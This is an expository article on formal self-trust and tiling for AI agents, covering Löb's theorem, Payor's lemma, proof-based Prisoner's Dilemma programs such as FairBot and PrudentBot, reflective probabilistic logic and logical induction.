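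The revised bot still refuses some harmless programs. Payor's example is a bot with one more □ in its condition, which accepts Y when T proves that T proves certified(Y). This bot is certified only if □□certified(Y) → □certified(Y) holds for every Y. For the program R that refuses chocolate, this formula becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound theory never does. If T is sound, the revised bot therefore refuses Payor's bot, even though Payor's bot would do no harm, because any Y it accepted would really be certified.

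### What certification guarantees

The revised bot proves only that each successor will come with a proof of the same kind, not that its line of successors will take the chocolate. Payor acknowledges that his bot still can't trust its own theory, and that the solution depends on the details of the problem. He hopes that a better theory would produce the solution automatically, perhaps by keeping track of proof lengths or by borrowing from parametric polymorphism.

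The designer can reach the stronger conclusion from outside T. Suppose T proves certified(X) and X accepts Y. T then proves that certified(Y) is provable. If T never proves that a proof exists when none does, there is a proof of certified(Y), and the designer can repeat the argument for Y's successors. At each stage T has proved that the program takes the chocolate. If the program refused, the steps of its run would give a proof in T that it refused, and T would be inconsistent. So the guarantee needs more than the consistency of T, but it doesn't need every theorem of T to be true.

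The guarantee can fail after one step if T is merely consistent. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but it proves □⊥, and therefore proves □certified(Y) for every Y. So T proves that any program that takes the chocolate is certified. Let X take the chocolate and accept every program. The revised bot accepts X, and X accepts R, which refuses the chocolate.

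The method can fail for some goals even if T is sound. Suppose someone must eventually press a button, and call a program certified if it either presses the button or hands over to a provably certified successor. Consider a program that hands over to its own copy if T proves that it is certified, and otherwise presses the button. The program meets the definition whichever it does, and T can prove this from the code. The program therefore hands over to its copy, which does the same, and no one ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox again. The paradox does not arise in the chocolate problem because each program must take the chocolate itself.

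### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get 0.

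The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. In the 1980s, game theorists described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even trivially. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

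FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot is "unexploitable", meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rule.

Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ now mean provability in Peano arithmetic. The proof that Barasz and colleagues give doesn't need the programs to have the same code:

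1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both yields a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Line 3 is self-trust about mutual cooperation. The warehouse program can't prove self-trust about its copy's safety without first proving the copy safe, because a proof doesn't change what the copy does. For FairBot, however, a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, and anyone can verify this by reading the code. Smullyan's patient was in a similar position, because his cure worked if he believed in it.

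FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different theories. For example, one FairBot can search for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain the proof above.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn an extra point at no risk. PrudentBot avoids this. It cooperates with X only if both of these conditions hold:

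- Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The axiom is needed to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Since DefectBot never cooperates, such a proof would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic can't rule that out without the extra axiom.

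So FairBot meets the second condition. FairBot and PrudentBot then each cooperate exactly when they can prove that the other does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with its copy, because PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails the second condition.

A slightly less demanding version of FairBot cooperates whenever Peano arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates. According to a comment on the post *Is there only one FairBot* (2026), this program is still unexploitable and still cooperates with its copy, but PrudentBot defects against it. To show that the program defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which amounts to its own consistency. The program fails PrudentBot's test for nearly the same reason that the bot with an extra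 □ failed the chocolate test. In both cases, the refused program is harmless if the theory is sound, but the program that refuses it can't prove that it is harmless.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem isn't the only way to reach mutual cooperation. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, replaces it with a lemma by Payor:

> If a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, it proves x.

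The proof takes six lines.

| Line | Theorem | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and K, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Propositional logic, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Modus ponens, from lines 3 and 5 |

Löb's theorem starts from □x → x, which is line 4 here, and needs an auxiliary Curry sentence for x and positive introspection to reach x. Payor's lemma needs neither, because the theory proves that x follows from *believing* □x → x, and line 5 supplies that belief. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the new cooperation proof and about 18 for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

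For a belief operator that satisfies the derivability conditions, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x and so the two results have equivalent hypotheses. The lemma is useful for operators without positive introspection. In the logic with distribution, D and necessitation, which is consistent with self-reference, the agent proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥, so Löb's theorem fails while Payor's lemma still holds. By necessitation, the agent also believes □⊥ → ⊥, but it can't prove that ⊥ follows from this belief, so the lemma's hypothesis fails for x = ⊥.

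The cooperation proof still uses self-reference. The statement x describes the actions of programs that refer to their own behaviour, so their code provides the fixed point that Löb's proof has to construct separately.

### Cooperation in a group

Critch states his result for three programs. Let A, B and C be the statements that each of them cooperates, and let E be the statement that all three do. The programs may use different extensions of Peano arithmetic, so let ■X mean that all three theories prove X. Each program follows this rule:

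> Cooperate if your own theory proves ■E → E.

A program with this rule checks that the group would cooperate if everyone could prove that it does (■E → E). If all three theories prove ■E → E, all three programs cooperate, so ■(■E → E) → E. The operator ■ satisfies necessitation and distribution because the provability operator of each theory does. Payor's lemma then gives E, so everyone cooperates.

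The rule can be unsafe if the theories differ in strength. Suppose A's program uses PA+1, the other two theories are plain Peano arithmetic, and C's program always defects. Peano arithmetic can prove from C's code that E is false, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved E. PA+1 proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it proves that ■E is false. The conditional ■E → E then follows trivially, and A's program cooperates with a defector. A FairBot that uses PA+1 doesn't have this weakness, because it requires a proof that its opponent cooperates.

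A group can avoid the problem by having every member search for proofs in the same sound theory. By Löb's theorem, that theory proves □E → E only if it also proves E, and then E is true because the theory is sound. The rule is therefore safe. This argument uses Löb's theorem, which the cooperation proof did not use.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor's follow-up to Critch's post, describes other rules for groups. Under one, each member cooperates if it proves "if I provably cooperate, so will all the others". Under another, the members defer to a shared program that makes this check for everyone, but Payor warns that this invites manipulation if the program's checks are unreliable. He had hoped these constructions would generalise to cases that Löb's theorem can't handle. After writing them down, he realised that their core mechanism resembles the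 theorem, and he ended the post by using the mechanism to prove the theorem.

*Is there only one FairBot* shows that, for two players, Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's. Let P mean that the program cooperates and Q that its opponent does. Payor's condition is P ↔ □(□P → Q), and FairBot's is P ↔ □Q. If we substitute □Q for P in Payor's condition, the right side becomes □(□□Q → Q), which GL proves equivalent to □Q. So □Q is a solution, and it is the only one because fixed points are unique.

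*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Abram Demski, 2025) compares Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma as ways to make decisions. An agent that uses Löb's theorem looks for a good outcome x and arranges that believing x would make it true. An agent that uses Payor's lemma arranges that believing "my belief in x would be correct" would make x true. Demski worries that cooperation by Löb's theorem is fragile, because the difference between Peano arithmetic and PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even if the agents are nearly certain that both theories are sound. He thinks Payor's lemma may be easier to extend to degrees of belief, but he has not yet found the corresponding decision rule.

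### A PrudentBot built on the lemma

PrudentBot tests its opponent against DefectBot, which seems arbitrary, since the real question is how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot itself defected. Payor's condition suggests a more direct test. The program could cooperate exactly when Peano arithmetic proves both "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I provably defect, my opponent defects":

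> P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q).

Unfortunately, this program defects against its own copy. Since Q is P, the condition becomes □(□P → P) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬P). By Löb's theorem, the two parts are equivalent to □P and □¬P, which together are equivalent to □⊥. The program would therefore cooperate only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

It also defects against FairBot. Since FairBot cooperates when □P is true, the second part requires a proof that □¬P and □P are never both true, which would be a proof that the theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory would prove that the program defects, and FairBot would still find a proof that the program cooperates.

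The obvious repair, searching for the second proof in PA+1 as the original PrudentBot does, makes the program cooperate with its copy and with FairBot, but also with CooperateBot. Suppose that it provably cooperates with CooperateBot. PA+1 can then prove that the program does not provably defect, since otherwise Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. PA+1 therefore trivially proves "if I provably defect, my opponent defects", even though CooperateBot never defects. The program passes both tests and cooperates, so cooperation is a solution of its fixed-point equation, and it is the only solution because fixed points are unique.

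| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Payor's condition with a defection test | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| The same, with the defection test in PA+1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

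A sentence beginning "if I provably defect" is an ordinary conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. It is meant to test what would happen if the program made the other choice, but once the program can prove which choice it makes, the conditional no longer depends on the opponent. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects.

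### Limits on proof length

The programs so far search through all proofs, which no real program can do. Let FairBot(k) be a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols. One might expect two such programs to defect against each other, because each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no proof of k symbols could contain this regress.

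Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem which shows that they cooperate when k is large enough. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖ mean "there is a proof of at most k symbols". In a simple form, the theorem is:

> If a theory proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, it also proves p(k) for all k above some (possibly larger) number.

If p(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy", the hypothesis follows from FairBot's code. The regress never arises because the proof doesn't simulate either search. The proof treats every k in the same way, so its length varies mainly with the number of digits needed to write k, which is roughly log k. It therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and fits within it for large enough k.

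The warehouse program can prove □ₖq → q for any fixed k by checking every candidate proof, even if q is false. This doesn't conflict with the bounded theorem, whose hypothesis requires a single proof that covers every large k. The separate checks do not form one, because they get longer as k grows.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specify a proof system for these bounded programs and check the results in Lean 4. Their system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, but this doesn't affect the reliability of the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks each one.

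The bounded FairBot appears in their work as DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues settle this for their system by symmetry. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

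These are some of their machine-checked outcomes for large limits, with the choice of the program on the left given first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

CupodBot defects against its copy even though it cooperates by default. Löb's theorem applies to defection as well as to cooperation. A proof that the programs defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

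Some matches remain undecided because they depend on whether a program can prove that a search has failed. Consider a program that looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound theory can't contain such a proof, since finding it would make the program cooperate, so the search fails and the program defects. A proof of at most k symbols that the search fails would also show that the program defects. That is the proof the program was looking for, so it can't exist. A search of this size can therefore fail without there being a proof of at most k symbols that it fails.

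This matters when DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. That program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would yield a proof in their theory, about k symbols long, that the theory contains no contradiction of about k symbols. Whether proofs that short exist is an open problem, so the Lean theorem covers both possibilities.

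PrudentBot overcomes the corresponding problem by moving to PA+1, but a program with a length limit can only raise the limit. The same difficulty can affect a warehouse program whose copy acts only if it finds a proof that the act is safe. If the copy's search fails, the copy stays idle, but the parent may need a longer search than the copy's to prove that the copy will stay idle.

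## Self-referential degrees of belief

So far the warehouse program has either believed a sentence or not. It could instead assign each sentence a probability, and switch to its copy when the probability of "the copy is safe" is high enough. It would then need no proof of safety, but it could still form sentences about its own beliefs, such as "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3".

### The reflection scheme

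Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked in 2013 how accurately a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their answer a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own probability function with an error smaller than any positive fraction.

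Let P(φ) be the probability that the program assigns to the sentence φ. The assignment is coherent if there is a probability distribution over the models of the program's theory T such that, for every φ, P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. A model of T is a complete way for things to be that makes T's axioms true. A coherent assignment therefore gives every theorem of T probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0.

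The program's language also has a symbol for its probabilities. To keep the two apart, we can write P⌜φ⌝ when the symbol occurs inside a sentence. P(φ) is a number, while "P⌜φ⌝ < 0.3" is a sentence with a probability of its own. Coherence alone doesn't connect them. A coherent program could assign 1 to "the copy is safe" and 0 to "I assign 1 to 'the copy is safe'". The reflection scheme rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

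> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

If the program assigns probability 0.7 to rain, it is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the scheme doesn't make the program certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

Closed intervals would let the program be certain of its exact probabilities, since a and b could both be 0.7, but then no assignment would satisfy the scheme. Let k be a sentence equivalent to P⌜k⌝ < 1, or "I am not certain of this sentence". If P(k) were 1, the program would be certain that P⌜k⌝ = 1, and so that k is false. If P(k) were below 1, the program would be certain of that, and so certain of k. Both cases are contradictory. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* uses the same sentence to show that the open-interval scheme can't be strengthened to an "if and only if".

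### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses a fixed point among whole assignments instead of single sentences. Assume that T is consistent and that its axioms don't contain the new symbol. For any coherent assignment Q, let F(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that describe Q correctly, meaning that they assign probability 1 to a < P⌜φ⌝ < b whenever a < Q(φ) < b. An assignment P satisfies the scheme exactly when P belongs to F(P).

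Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies such a P. It concerns maps that take each point of a space to a set of points, and it has three requirements:

- **The space is compact and convex.** Coherent assignments form such a space. A mixture of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is any limit of coherent assignments.
- **Each F(Q) is non-empty and convex.** To find a member, take a model of T, let the symbol stand for Q, and give that model all the weight. If two assignments are certain of a sentence, so is any mixture of them.
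- **The graph of F is closed.** If assignments Qₙ approach Q, and members of F(Qₙ) approach R, then R must belong to F(Q).

The last requirement depends on the intervals being open. If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all sufficiently large n, so the members of F(Qₙ) assign the statement probability 1 for those n, and R does too. With closed intervals, Q(φ) could equal a while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly less than a, and R might not assign probability 1 to the corresponding statement.

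### Two sentences worked out

Let G be a sentence equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < p, where p is rational and 0 < p ≤ 1. If P(G) were greater than p, the program would be certain of that and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were less than p, the program would be certain that G is true, so P(G) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = p.

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes what the program believes when p = 0.3. The program is certain that its probability for G is between 0.2999 and 0.30001. It assigns a probability of about 0.3 to that value being slightly below 0.3, in which case G is true, and the remaining 0.7 to the value being 0.3 or higher.

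The Curry sentence needs a threshold t, which can be any rational number from 0 up to but not including 1:

> c ↔ (P⌜c⌝ > t → q)

There are three cases:

1. If P(c) < t, the program is certain that the condition P⌜c⌝ > t is false. The conditional is then certainly true, so P(c) = 1, which contradicts P(c) < t.
2. If P(c) > t, the program is certain that the condition is true. Then c and q certainly have the same truth value, so P(c) = P(q).
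3. The remaining possibility is P(c) = t.

Since q implies c, P(c) is never less than P(q). So if P(q) is above t, P(c) is too, and the second case gives P(c) = P(q). If P(q) is at most t, the second case is impossible and P(c) = t. Therefore

> **P(c) = max(P(q), t).**

Let q be "the copy is safe", and suppose T can neither prove nor refute it. With t = 0.9 and P(q) = 0.2, P(c) is 0.9. The weights are as follows:

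| q | Is P⌜c⌝ above 0.9? | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes or no | true | 0.2 |
| false | no | true | 0.7 |
| false | yes, by less than any positive fraction | false | 0.1 |

The Curry sentence doesn't force the probability of q up. We can fix P(q) at 0.2 by applying Kakutani's theorem only to assignments that give q this value. These assignments still form a compact convex space, and F still maps each of them to a set containing at least one such assignment, because T has models in which q is true and models in which it is false.

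### Where Löb's argument fails

□x can now be read as "my probability for x is above 0.9". In the example, the program is certain that P⌜q⌝ is below 0.3, so it is certain that □q is false and therefore that □q → q is true. It has complete self-trust about the copy's safety but assigns that safety a probability of only 0.2, so Löb's theorem fails for this kind of belief. The equivalence between the Curry sentence and self-trust also fails, because c has probability 0.9 and □q → q has probability 1.

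The proof of Löb's theorem fails at positive introspection, □c → □□c. The sentence □c can be true only in the first and last rows of the table, so its total probability is at most 0.3, and the program is therefore certain that □□c is false. But □c is true in the last row, which has weight 0.1, so the program can't be certain that □c implies □□c.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, made in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

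Self-trust holds even if □x means "my probability for x is exactly 1", because the program is still certain of □q → q for every sentence q. If it is certain of q, it is also certain of □q → q, which is weaker. If it is not certain of q, the scheme makes it certain that □q is false, and therefore that □q → q is true.

No consistent proof-based agent can do this, but the program ends up with a false belief about itself. It gives probability 1 to the sentence k, "I am not certain of this sentence", so it is certain of k and also certain that it isn't certain of k, like Smullyan's conceited visitor. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses k to show that adding the missing principle, "if φ is certain, it is certain that φ is certain", to a minimal set of axioms for self-referential probability makes them inconsistent.

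### What the program cannot know about itself

A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement found a sentence that shows how small the errors are. Let z be equivalent to P⌜z⌝ = 0. If P(z) were positive, the program would be certain that P⌜z⌝ is positive and therefore that z is false, which would make P(z) zero, a contradiction. So P(z) = 0, and the program is certain that z is false, meaning that P⌜z⌝ is not 0. But the scheme also makes it certain that P⌜z⌝ is below 1/n for each n. Its models must therefore contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Like McGee's ω-inconsistent theory, the program believes that some number has a property while believing of each particular number that it does not.

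The program also can't believe the scheme as a general law about itself. Let R be the sentence "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection scheme for every φ, a and b". Suppose R is true. Then P⌜k⌝ can't be below 1, because if it were, the program would be certain that it was, and so certain of k. So R implies P⌜k⌝ = 1, which makes k false. Since P(k) = 1, the program must give R probability 0, even though R is true.

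*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a more general version. Its author had hoped that a program could give its own reflection principle a small positive probability and gain more self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on it, but a program can't condition on a sentence of probability 0. A commenter suggested allowing the program a fixed error ε. This works for each sentence φ separately, but another commenter recalled that Christiano had an argument, never written up, that for small ε it can't work for all sentences at once.

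The warehouse program trusts each of its beliefs separately. But an argument for handing over control has to cover everything the copy will ever do, so it requires a general statement about the copy's probabilities. R is the most obvious candidate.

Infinitesimals can also distort decisions. Suppose an agent can take either option A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or option B, which pays 5. G is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1". Since P(G) = 0.1, A is worth 9. Another of Yudkowsky's readers described a probability assignment that apparently satisfies the scheme and still makes the agent take B. The agent is certain that it won't take A, so it treats P⌜A⌝ as infinitesimal. It can then believe that G would be more likely than not if it took A, because the scheme doesn't constrain the ratio of two infinitesimals. It therefore takes B and never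 finds out that it was wrong.

Kakutani's theorem also gives no way to compute the assignment. No computable function can assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* defines an assignment that a machine could compute with an oracle for whether any given program halts. An ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values, but it can't determine when they have settled. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that coherent probabilities over arithmetic without any reflection scheme can also be computed with a halting oracle.

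Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to express self-referential probability*, instead gives up exact probabilities for some sentences. Her construction, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, assigns these sentences a range of probabilities. She also argues that principles about introspection should be stated with a truth predicate.

### Logical induction and self-trust

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that does compute its probabilities, though they can be badly wrong at first. Its probability for a sentence φ on day n is the price Pₙ(φ) it sets for a share that is worth 1 if φ is true. Imaginary traders buy and sell these shares. Each trader is an efficient program whose orders vary continuously with the prices. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a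 limited loss.

A logical inductor can estimate its own prices. For each day n, let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below p". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that these prices converge to p. It compares this to a person assigning a probability to the claim "a brain scanner will find that you assign this claim less than 80% at 10am tomorrow". The person's probability should end up so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scanner will find. The inductor's price can stay this close to p because traders can't react abruptly when the price crosses p.

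The theorem closest to the warehouse program's problem is self-trust. Let m be a day after n, chosen by a suitable computable rule, and let I be 1 if the inductor's price for φ on day m is above p, and 0 if it is not. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. As n grows, any amount by which the following inequality fails shrinks to zero:

> Eₙ(I × truth value of φ) ≥ p × Eₙ(I)

Here φ and p may change with n, and in the exact statement I rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a narrow band of prices. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(I) shows roughly that, conditional on later assigning φ a probability above p, the inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least p. The inductor doesn't need to be able to predict its later probability or the reasons for it. When it considers a high later price very unlikely, both sides are close to 0 and the theorem tells us little. A companion theorem shows that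 the inductor's present expectation of a quantity approaches its present expectation of its later expectation of that quantity. If it assigns probability 0.6 today to the copy being safe, it doesn't expect its probability next month to average 0.8.

To see why self-trust holds in the limit, suppose the inequality failed by at least 0.05 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a contract that pays 1 if φ is true and the later price is high, and sell p contracts that each pay 1 if the later price is high. If the later price is high, the trader can then sell φ for more than p. The trader gains about 0.05 on average each time, so its profits would grow without bound.

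If the inequality fails on only a thousand days, however, the trader's profit is limited, which the definition of a logical inductor allows. The theorem gives no day after which the inductor's trust is reliable, and Demski and colleagues point out that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious weakness for a program that must decide today whether to hand over control.

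### Tiling for logical inductors

Tiling concerns an agent's actions as well as the beliefs that self-trust covers. There is a limited tiling result for an inductor that chooses between two actions each day. A known, computable utility function scores the infinite sequence of its choices. Choices far in the future make very little difference to the score, so each day's stakes are rescaled to keep them from shrinking to zero. The inductor takes the action with the higher expected utility. It could instead let another program B make the next k choices, but for any fixed k and any efficient B, the advantage it expects from doing so becomes zero or negative in the limit.

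The proof extends trust one day at a time. The agent considers what it will expect tomorrow, uses the theorem about later expectations to reach the same judgement today, and replaces B's choice with its own. The proof must assume that "I will take an action" and "I will take this particular best action" have the same expected utility in the limit, even after B has made some of the past choices.

Several obstacles stand in the way of a stronger result:

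- **The other program must be simple.** The agent has to work out B's choices in advance, and it can't do that if B consults the inductor's own future prices. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor as capable as the agent.
- **The agent has to remember what it did.** Without a record of its past actions, the traders may not find the sentences that describe its situation. If it will forget something it knows now, its later opinion is also a poorer guide.
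- **It gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take.** The agent may misjudge a rewrite indefinitely because it never tries it.
- **An environment can punish predictability.** If it penalises whatever the inductor would do, and keeps doing so after a rewrite, the agent has a reason to become something else.
- **The utility function settles the decision theory.** It scores any sequence of actions directly, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on a long sequence of actions instead gives unstable estimates, because the sequence has a tiny probability.

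The restriction to a fixed k is hard to remove. Each day's error goes to zero, but if k grows with n, new errors keep appearing before the old ones have become small. When its goal keeps moving further into the future, the agent may be sure that following a plan at every step would reach the goal and still not start, because it isn't quite sure that it will choose to follow the plan at every step.

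### A probabilistic Payor's lemma

Demski asked in March 2023 whether Payor's lemma, the replacement for Löb's theorem in some cooperation proofs, has a probabilistic version. Let □x mean "a program's probability for x is above p", with p below 1. Then □ does not fully distribute over implication. With p = 0.9, the program can assign probability 0.92 to both "the truck has arrived" and "if the truck has arrived, the order is complete", but only 0.84 to "the order is complete". But Payor's proof needs only the weaker rule that if x implies y, then □x implies □y.

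LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* lists a November 2023 post that claims a proof for the assignments of Christiano and his co-authors. The post's author later added that its framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions.

The lemma itself does hold if the program is also certain that its probabilities are coherent, which the reflection scheme allows. Suppose the program is certain of □(□x → x) → x. Since x implies □x → x, coherence makes it certain that □x implies □(□x → x), and therefore that □x implies x. The scheme then makes it certain that its probability for □x → x is above p, so it is certain of x.

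However, the lemma implies very little about such a program. If P(x) is below p, the program is certain that □x is false, so it is certain of □x → x. If P(x) is above p, it is certain of □x, so □x → x has the same probability as x, which is above p. Therefore, unless P(x) is exactly p, the program is certain of □(□x → x) whatever the content of x, and the lemma's hypothesis amounts to certainty in x.

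This ruins the post's cooperation rule, which replaces "provable" with "likely" in Critch's rule. Each member cooperates if it gives a high enough probability to "if we are likely to all cooperate, we will". If one member always defects, the others are certain that they don't consider universal cooperation likely. The conditional is then trivially true, so they cooperate with the defector, which could also sometimes happen under Critch's rule.

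As of its last edit in May 2026, LessWrong's page still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* approaches tiling through decisions. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect no gain from changing its successor, rather than prove that the successor is safe. Demski and colleagues say that one moment of an agent trusts another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second when it has the chance.

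They study two versions of updateless decision theory, both due to Wei Dai. UDT 1.1 uses the agent's original probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a table that gives an action for every possible observation. UDT 1.0 uses the same probabilities but chooses only the action for the current observation.

For UDT 1.1, the only assumption is that a policy's value depends solely on its outward behaviour. Any policy that rewrites the agent then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without the rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles all its future actions in one calculation and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

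UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, in situations it can tell apart, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% probability that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 and green $2, so it presses red. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. One theorem removes this reason by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action the policy takes at least as highly as the action it would take itself. Demski and colleagues object that this derives trust from an unjustified assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

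Their main theorem uses five other assumptions. Suppose that on Monday the warehouse program can overwrite what it will do in one situation on Tuesday.

| Assumption | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite changes the action in exactly one other situation, and can't install another rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth as much as pretending to make it and then taking the installed action anyway. |
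| Faith in joint argmax | The program values "Tuesday's half of the best pair of actions, whatever it is" at least as highly as the best pair it can name. |
| Action coordination | It is certain that the action that looks best on Tuesday by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | It is certain that on Tuesday it will take the action its rule recommends. |

By fairness, a rewrite is worth the same as some pair of actions, a harmless one on Monday and the installed one on Tuesday, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By faith in joint argmax, the program does at least as well if it only supposes that Tuesday's action will be the one in the best pair. By coordination, its rule will recommend that action on Tuesday, and by the last assumption the program already expects to follow its rule. So some ordinary action on Monday is at least as good as the rewrite.

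The program therefore trusts Tuesday's decision without knowing what it will be. But faith in joint argmax nearly removes this uncertainty. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also has the program calculate expectations about its own expectations, which an ordinary probability distribution can't always do consistently. Demski and colleagues suggest using the reflection scheme of Christiano and his co-authors, although the program couldn't compute the resulting probabilities.

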